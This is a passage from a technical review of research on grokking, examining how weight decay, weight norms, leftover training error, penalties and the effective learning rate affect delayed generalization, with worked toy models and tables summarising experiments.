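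Weight decay then slowly shrinks the difference, and the weights slide along the zero-loss line towards (1, 1), the point on the line closest to zero. Their norm falls from 2 to 1.41. Solving the two equations for Musat's three values of λ gives:

| λ | Time for the difference to fall by 90% | Final weights | Final training error (2 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 115 | 0.995, 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 0.952, 0.952 | 0.095 |
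| 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.909, 0.909 | 0.182 |

Stronger decay makes the model reach the rule sooner but leaves it less accurate. At λ = 0, the difference never changes, so the model stays at (0, 2). Rounding plays no part in this, and the outputs do not grow without bound.

We can't tell from the norm alone whether this model generalizes, because the norm is 1.41 both at the start of training, when the model gets the training example wrong, and at the end. The relevant comparison is between the norms of solutions that fit the data.

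Finding the smallest-norm solution also helps only when that solution follows the right rule. The same training example is consistent with "double the second number". If that were the true rule, the model would learn it almost immediately, and weight decay would then gradually destroy it.

### Leftover error and feature learning

In the table, weight decay always leaves a small training error. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) argue that this leftover error, the residual, drives feature learning after memorization.

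In the two-weight model at (0, 2), weight decay keeps the sum of the weights short of 2 by about λ. The resulting error pushes both weights up at a rate of 2λ. Decay pulls the second weight down at a rate of 4λ but has no effect on the first, which is zero. The first weight therefore grows and the second shrinks, both at a rate of 2λ. The first weight grows only because weight decay stops the model from fitting its example exactly.

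Pracher and colleagues derive the general version for homogeneous networks of degree D. They divide the target outputs into separate patterns, using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly small weight changes affect the outputs. Each pattern j has a strength Λ_j, which is large if the current features can fit it easily. If the features stay fixed, the fraction of the pattern that the network fails to fit is

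Dλ / (Λ_j + Dλ)

Here λ includes a correction for how the experimenter averages the loss. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the network leaves 2% of the target unfitted for a pattern of strength 1 and 67% for a pattern of strength 0.01. The error is therefore concentrated in the patterns the network represents poorly.

In modular addition, the useful patterns are waves, like those in the trigonometric circuit. Pracher and colleagues follow one of them, with target size y, and approximate the growth of its strength as

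dΛ/dt = 2λ[ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

where a measures how strongly the error along this pattern improves the features for it. The first term in the brackets comes from the leftover error and the second from the direct shrinkage by weight decay. Both are multiplied by λ. If λ is zero, the strength stops changing once the network has fitted its data. If λ is too large, the strength settles below the level needed for generalization.

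This account seems to describe largely the same process as Boursier et al. and Musat, but in terms of the network's features instead of its norm. In this account, weight decay does more than stabilize training, because it keeps producing the error from which the network learns.

### Testing the spectral theory

To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using 368 of the 529 pairs. They tried every combination of 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. Each of the 7,560 runs started from the same weights and lasted 24,000 updates.

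When the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ was small, the networks memorized the training pairs but didn't generalize within the training budget. In the range of settings where networks grokked, the time until test accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). At weak decay, networks grokked within the budget if ηλ multiplied by the number of updates exceeded about 2.6, which is enough for decay alone to shrink a weight about 14-fold. Above λ ≈ 0.0008, networks generally failed to fit the training set or lost their fit. One reached 95% training accuracy and then fell to 20%.

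The weak-decay runs also suggest that a shallow network doesn't automatically grok under squared error. If this network has another bias towards the general rule, that bias was too slow to produce generalization within 24,000 updates at most learning rates. Pracher and colleagues didn't test λ = 0, so a slower route to generalization remains possible.

The timing doesn't confirm that leftover error drives feature learning, because models with fixed features can show the same 1/(ηλ) delay, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge. The fit to the boundary of the grokking region is also limited evidence. In the fitted equation, the strength of the useful pattern needs to grow by only 0.03% to take the network from memorizing to generalizing, and a separate constant slows this growth by a factor of 25. Pracher and colleagues treat these numbers as effective quantities, not measurements of the features.

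Direct measurements give better support. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the wave patterns in the kernel kept getting clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was flat for much of that time.

Pracher and colleagues also tried improving the features early. For the first 3,000 updates, they added a penalty that pushed a network's kernel towards that of a previously trained network. Across 40 matched pairs, the average time to 50% test accuracy fell from 20,200 updates to 13,528. This supports the idea that slow feature learning causes the delay. But the previously trained network's kernel contained information about the rule, so the speedup doesn't show where features come from in ordinary training.

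They report similar timing in a transformer, but this run is a poor test of the stabilizer account because they applied squared error to the softmax probabilities rather than the raw outputs. Larger logits can still bring the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so training can still reduce the loss by increasing the logits.

### When weight decay prevents generalization

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model that groks under squared error with no weight decay. Each training example has a label y of 1 or −1, one faint feature equal to εy, and d features of pure noise. The model's output is

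uvεy + (noise features weighted by w)

The faint feature always predicts the label, but it doesn't contribute much until the model makes the product uv large. Meanwhile, the model can use the noise to fit most of the training labels quickly.

With n training examples and fewer than n noise features, the noise can't fit every label exactly. Some error remains, and it slowly enlarges uv until the model relies on the real feature. The time this takes is on the order of

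ℓ = n / (2ε(n − d))

For n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, this is 500 units of time, while the noise weights settle much faster. With more noise features than examples, the model can fit the training set perfectly using noise alone, and Gning and Dohmatob's slow-phase analysis gives a final test accuracy of 50%, chance level. In both cases the outcome depends on whether any training error remains, which fits the explanation suggested above for shallow and deep networks.

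Weight decay is harmful here. The table gives estimates of the time to 95% test accuracy in the same example, based on Gning and Dohmatob's formula and the assumption that the real feature starts at 1% of its full contribution.

| λ | Estimated time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 3,900 |
| 0.00015 | 4,800 |
| 0.001 | never |

Above about λ = 0.00017, the model can't reach 95% however long it trains. With 395 noise features instead of 360, it couldn't reach 95% even at λ = 0.00001.

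This happens because fitting the real feature requires a large weight norm. Because ε is only 0.01, the product uv must reach 100, which requires a squared norm of at least 200. The best fit from noise alone has a squared norm of about 9. Weight decay therefore favours the noise, even though the noise fits the data less well. This result is consistent with the selection claim, which is that decay helps only when the general rule has a smaller weight norm than the alternative.

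Delayed generalization provably occurs without weight decay in this model, but the model is far simpler than a network learning modular addition. It only has to amplify a useful feature already present in the input, whereas the modular addition network has to build its features first. Gning and Dohmatob name this kind of feature discovery as the natural next step.

### When weight decay begins to set the pace

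The theories with a slow phase imply that extra weight decay should speed up generalization once that phase has begun. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for the start of that phase by changing the strength of decay for 500 epochs at a time and then restoring it. They tried ten changes at thousands of starting points, producing 239,260 altered runs from 70 original ones.

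One task was to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. In an example run, the network fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing weight decay early in this interval had no consistent effect. Starting at about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, increasing weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner and decreasing it made the network generalize later, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared.

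The same pattern appeared on sparse parity and modular addition, though the timing differed. Weight decay therefore doesn't seem to start determining the pace as soon as a network memorizes its training set.

Lin and Wang also compared the weights of the altered and original networks when each first reached the same test accuracy, measuring the test loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. After early changes in weight decay, the loss along the line could be high, so the networks had probably reached different kinds of solution. The loss barely rose after late changes. Late changes thus mainly affected when the network generalized, which resembles the slow slide along a surface in Boursier and colleagues' theory.

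On the odd-or-even task, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for most of the wait. Lin and Wang suggest that the loss gradient roughly cancelled the shrinkage from decay. Weight decay can therefore influence the timing long before the total norm starts to fall, so a flat norm isn't good evidence that decay is inactive. These runs are unusual, though, because only 105 of the 1,000 networks Lin and Wang trained had a long wait followed by a sharp rise and high final accuracy, and they selected 30 of those.

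All three tasks used cross-entropy, so these experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts. A temporary increase in weight decay could speed up generalization by moving the network towards a lower-norm solution or by shrinking its logits. Repeating the experiment with squared error on the raw outputs would remove most of the second effect. If late increases still made generalization happen earlier, in proportion to their size, that would be strong evidence that weight decay does more than stabilize the logits.

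## Generalization while the weight norm grows

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues argue that a network with large weights generalizes when weight decay or some other regularization brings its norm down. Boursier and colleagues also attribute the late jump in test accuracy to slow norm reduction. But some networks generalize late while their norm is rising, as the StableMax runs did. Several studies cite other such cases as evidence that the norm doesn't explain grokking.

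### Rewarding a larger norm

*Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) repeated the *Omnigrok* experiment on 1,000 MNIST images, with starting weights eight times the usual size and λ = 0.01. In the ordinary run, the weight norm fell by about half over 100,000 steps and test accuracy rose late. Golechha then subtracted 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the squared norm from the loss, which rewards larger weights. The norm rose roughly fourfold, and the network still grokked.

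So the total norm doesn't have to fall, but the weights that the network relies on may not have grown. The reward pushes a weight θ outwards with a gradient of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ θ. If Adam's ε had its usual value of 10⁻⁸, this push is stronger than weight decay only for weights whose typical gradient is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The network probably hardly uses many of these weights. For example, the edges of MNIST images are blank, and a weight attached to a pixel that is zero in every training image gets no gradient from the loss. The reward could make such a weight 20 times larger in 100,000 steps without changing any training output. Measuring the norm without these little-used weights would show whether the rest grew too.

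Weight decay stayed on in Golechha's MNIST run, and the weight norm fell in the run on IMDb film reviews. Truong and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe both results as grokking without weight decay at a rising norm. It is also unclear which loss Golechha used on MNIST, since the text gives cross-entropy and the table of settings lists squared error.

A falling norm can still be essential. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports an MNIST experiment in which generalization came entirely from the falling norm. The experiment used the same number of images and the same inflated starting weights as Prieto and colleagues' cross-entropy run. The result is unsurprising when the starting logits are so large, and the paper adds that it doesn't make a falling norm necessary in every case.

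### Learning from a network that has already grokked

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report in *When Data Falls Short* networks that generalize without weight decay while their weight norm rises continuously. They trained a one-layer transformer on 35% of the pairs modulo 113 until it grokked. They then used its output probabilities to help train a second network, the student, on addition or subtraction modulo 107, a technique called distillation.

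An ordinary network trained on 20% of the pairs failed to grok within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. The students generalized quickly even when trained with Adam and no weight decay. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a shrinking weight norm is fundamental to grokking, and that their results contradict Varma and colleagues' explanation.

The first conclusion holds for these students, but they were trained to match the probabilities of a teacher that had already learned modular addition and subtraction. Those probabilities could carry information about the rule. Matching finite targets also reduces the pressure to keep enlarging the logits. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a network finds the rule without a teacher.

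Weight decay did help in the more relevant comparison, the one without a teacher. When trained on 30% of the pairs, the network with decay grokked within 15,000 iterations and the one without it didn't. Singh and colleagues used StableMax to avoid numerical problems, so softmax collapse is an unlikely reason for the failure. The network without decay might have grokked in a longer run, since Prieto and colleagues' StableMax networks did so without decay on 40% of the pairs.

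### Penalties other than weight decay

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaces weight decay with another form of regularization, either an L1 penalty, which favours solutions with many zero weights, or a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low-rank weight matrices (those with few independent rows).

Both penalties produced grokking in a small ReLU network trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 97. Weaker penalties and lower learning rates lengthened the delay before generalization, as they do with weight decay. Under the L1 penalty, the network generalized even though the L2 norm of its weights rose. Grokking under L1 also suggests that Nanda and colleagues' L1 runs failed because their penalties were too strong, although they used a transformer.

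Notsawo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, other weak penalties also lead to two phases like those Boursier and colleagues describe for weight decay. After fitting its data, the network moves towards the solution with the smallest penalty over a further time of order 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty.

A model with two weights shows how the L2 norm can rise on the way. Suppose that the true weights are (1, 0) and that the only training example requires 2a₁ + a₂ = 2. Both of these solutions fit it:

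| Weights | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0), the true rule | 1 | 1 |

Trained from zero without a penalty, the model stops at (0.8, 0.4), which is also the solution that weak weight decay favours. A weak L1 penalty then moves it to (1, 0). The L1 norm falls, the L2 norm rises, and the model generalizes.

Notsawo and colleagues' main experiment is a larger version of this. The model has to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With η = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁵, the training error fell to about 10⁻⁶ long before the model recovered the numbers. A long delay is expected because the L1 penalty pushes each weight by only a millionth per step.

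Weight decay alone can't solve this problem. If the measurements are random, the smallest-norm solution has on average 30% of the true solution's squared norm. A model that starts there has to increase its norm by about 80% to reach the true solution, but weight decay reduces the norm. Notsawo and colleagues found that large starting weights with weak decay produced a sudden late change in test error, but the model still didn't learn the right answer.

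This result is a counterexample to the claim that the general rule always has the smallest L2 norm. It still fits the broader idea behind the selection claim, because the penalty determines which solution the model reaches. Runaway logits and softmax collapse can't explain the result, since the model uses squared error and has no softmax. The evidence from modular addition is less clear, because an L1 penalty also restrains the weights that produce the logits.

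Adding depth can replace the L1 penalty. Notsawo and colleagues wrote each unknown number as a product of several weights and started training with small weights. Gradient descent then found the sparse solution without any penalty. Since the weights start small, their norm has to grow during training.

Depth also changes what weight decay favours. If a number a is the product of two weights u and v, then

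u² + v² ≥ 2|uv| = 2|a|

with equality when u and v are the same size. The smallest L2 penalty that can produce a is therefore proportional to |a|, so weight decay on the two factors acts like an L1 penalty on their product. With three or more factors, the preference for sparse solutions is even stronger. In that case, large starting weights and weak decay did lead to grokking and to the right answer. Whether weight decay selects the general rule therefore depends partly on the architecture.

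### Sparse networks with the same starting norm

*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) presents evidence from pruned networks against the weight norm as the explanation for grokking. Minegishi et al. trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it grokked, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained them. This time, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy.

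Pruning also lowers the starting norm, so Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the weights of full networks to match the pruned network's norm. These networks generalized much later than the pruned one. Networks with the same number of weights as the pruned one, but pruned by methods that use only information from the start of training, did no better than the full network. Neither a small starting norm nor sparsity alone explains the speedup.

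But the L2 norm fell in all of the networks as test accuracy rose, so this isn't a case of generalization at a rising norm. The networks also ended with similar norms. Matching the starting norms doesn't make the networks equally efficient. The pruned network kept weights selected using a network that had already learned the rule, so it probably had a head start in forming the generalizing circuit. That is compatible with Varma and colleagues' explanation, in which the delay depends on how slowly this circuit forms.

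In another test, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorized its training set and removed weights without changing the rest. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 95% after 1,000 epochs and 100% after 1,400. Removing weights can only lower the norm, so this result isn't evidence against norm reduction either. It shows that a memorizing network can already contain most of a generalizing one.

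### Rising norm and rising efficiency

The rising-norm cases refute the claim that the total norm has to fall before a network can generalize, as Truong's clamped networks already had. Singh and colleagues also say that the rising norm contradicts circuit efficiency, but this doesn't follow, because efficiency is about the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logits, not the norms of one network at two different times.

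Suppose that a three-layer network without bias terms has a norm of 10 after memorizing and a norm of 12 after generalizing. Its normalized margin is its smallest training margin divided by the cube of the norm:

| Network | Weight norm | Smallest margin | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| After memorizing | 10 | 4 | 0.0040 |
| Same solution, weights scaled up | 12 | 6.9 | 0.0040 |
| After generalizing | 12 | 12 | 0.0069 |

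The norm rises by 20%, but the normalized margin rises by 74%. The memorizing network would need a norm of 14.4 to reach a margin of 12 by scaling up its weights. The generalizing solution is therefore more efficient, even though the network's norm has grown.

Based on Lyu and Li's theorem, we expect this pattern in training without weight decay, so a rising norm is not evidence against a preference for efficient solutions.

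These studies did not test the efficiency explanation, which would have required recording training margins alongside the norm. Golechha tracked three other quantities, including how much the outputs change after removing a random 10% of a layer's weights, but none compares the margin with the norm. A normalized margin that fell as test accuracy rose would be a serious problem for that explanation. An even better test would be to train networks that can only memorize, as Varma and colleagues did with random labels, and compare their norms with those of generalizing networks at the same margin.

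In a network with LayerNorm, the comparison should leave out the weights that can grow without affecting the logits.

### The effective learning rate

A third explanation of weight decay is that it keeps the effective learning rate high. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that a network groks when its updates are large enough, relative to its weights, to change its internal features. As the weights grow, updates of the same size change the features less, and weight decay counters this by keeping the weights small. This explanation doesn't depend on efficient solutions or the size of the logits.

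The argument is exact for a network whose outputs stay the same when all its weights are multiplied by a number c. The gradient g then becomes g/c, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

cθ − η(g/c) = c[θ − (η/c²)g]

Adam's steps u have roughly the same length however large the gradient is, so an Adam step gives

cθ − ηu = c[θ − (η/c)u]

Doubling the weights therefore has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to a quarter with gradient descent, or to half with Adam.

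Lyle and colleagues tested the idea on a one-layer transformer trained for a million steps on 20% of the pairs modulo 117. Without LayerNorm, networks whose weight norm could vary needed strong weight decay to generalize reliably, and the learning rate mattered more than λ. Networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to their original norm generalized quickly with every seed.

This fits their explanation but also fits the claim about logit growth, because in a network without LayerNorm, rescaling the weights also limits the logits. Lyle and colleagues also found that stronger decay can make up for a lower learning rate. The theories in which decay slowly moves the weights to a lower-norm solution predict the same trade-off, since each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight.

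A second experiment changed the learning rate while the norm stayed fixed. Lyle and colleagues trained a network with LayerNorm at a rate too low for grokking, then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 produced grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The features also changed much more at the higher rate.

This is better evidence for the effective learning rate, but the network also needed weight decay on LayerNorm's own scale parameters, and in the usual form of AdamW a higher learning rate speeds up that decay too. Without this extra decay, the rescaled networks with LayerNorm failed to generalize at all. Lyle and colleagues think LayerNorm made the inputs to the attention layer too large, which made attention hard to train. They conclude that changing the features isn't enough if the network only moves from one poor solution to another.

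### Testing the effective learning rate

Truong and colleagues' clamped networks provide a test, because their experiments varied both the norm and the learning rate. If only the ratio of the two mattered, a higher learning rate should cancel out a higher norm. It didn't come close:

| Learning rate | Weight norm | Relative effective learning rate | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.4 | 1 | 1,492 |
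| 0.008 | 62.8 | 5.9 | 8,007 |

The second group had nearly six times the effective learning rate but took more than five times as long to grok. Truong and colleagues estimate that varying the norm across the range they tested changed grokking time about 19-fold, while varying the learning rate changed it only about twofold. In these networks, the norm must affect grokking time mainly through something other than the effective learning rate.

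Truong's temperature experiment suggests that this is the size of the logits. Raising the temperature cut the delay by almost three quarters. The norm and the learning rate stayed the same, so the effective learning rate, as Lyle and colleagues define it for Adam, did not change either.

A defender could say that the actual updates differed. Adam takes shorter steps when gradients get close to ε, and smaller logits keep the gradients larger. This effect probably explains little here, because no examples had passed the float32 collapse threshold at this norm, and Adam's steps start to shrink only at slightly larger margins. With large logits, more of each step may also go into scaling the weights, which the clamp then undoes. That would leave less of the step to change the weights' direction, even at the same learning rate. Measuring how far the weight vector rotates at each step would test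 this, but a positive result would also support the logit-growth claim.

The effective learning rate may matter more in networks with LayerNorm, which could explain why Truong and colleagues found that the weight norm had a much smaller effect there.

The effect of weight decay strength on grokking time is also hard to explain by the effective learning rate alone. In Truong and colleagues' free runs, reducing λ from 3 to 0.3 raised the norm at grokking from about 49 to 63, which with Adam lowers the effective learning rate by only 22%. In Xu's experiments, a tenfold reduction in λ made grokking take about seven times as long. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of networks differ, and the norms might differ more earlier in training than they do at grokking.

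The rising-norm cases are also hard to reconcile with the effective-learning-rate explanation. Golechha's network generalized despite a fourfold rise in its norm, which at a constant learning rate cuts Adam's effective learning rate to a quarter. If the growth was mostly in idle weights, the effective learning rate of the others may have stayed high. The StableMax networks also generalized as their norm rose, so a falling effective learning rate doesn't always prevent grokking.

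The effective learning rate does not explain ungrokking either. A high rate could help a network leave its current solution, but it does not explain why the network loses the general rule only when the training set is small.
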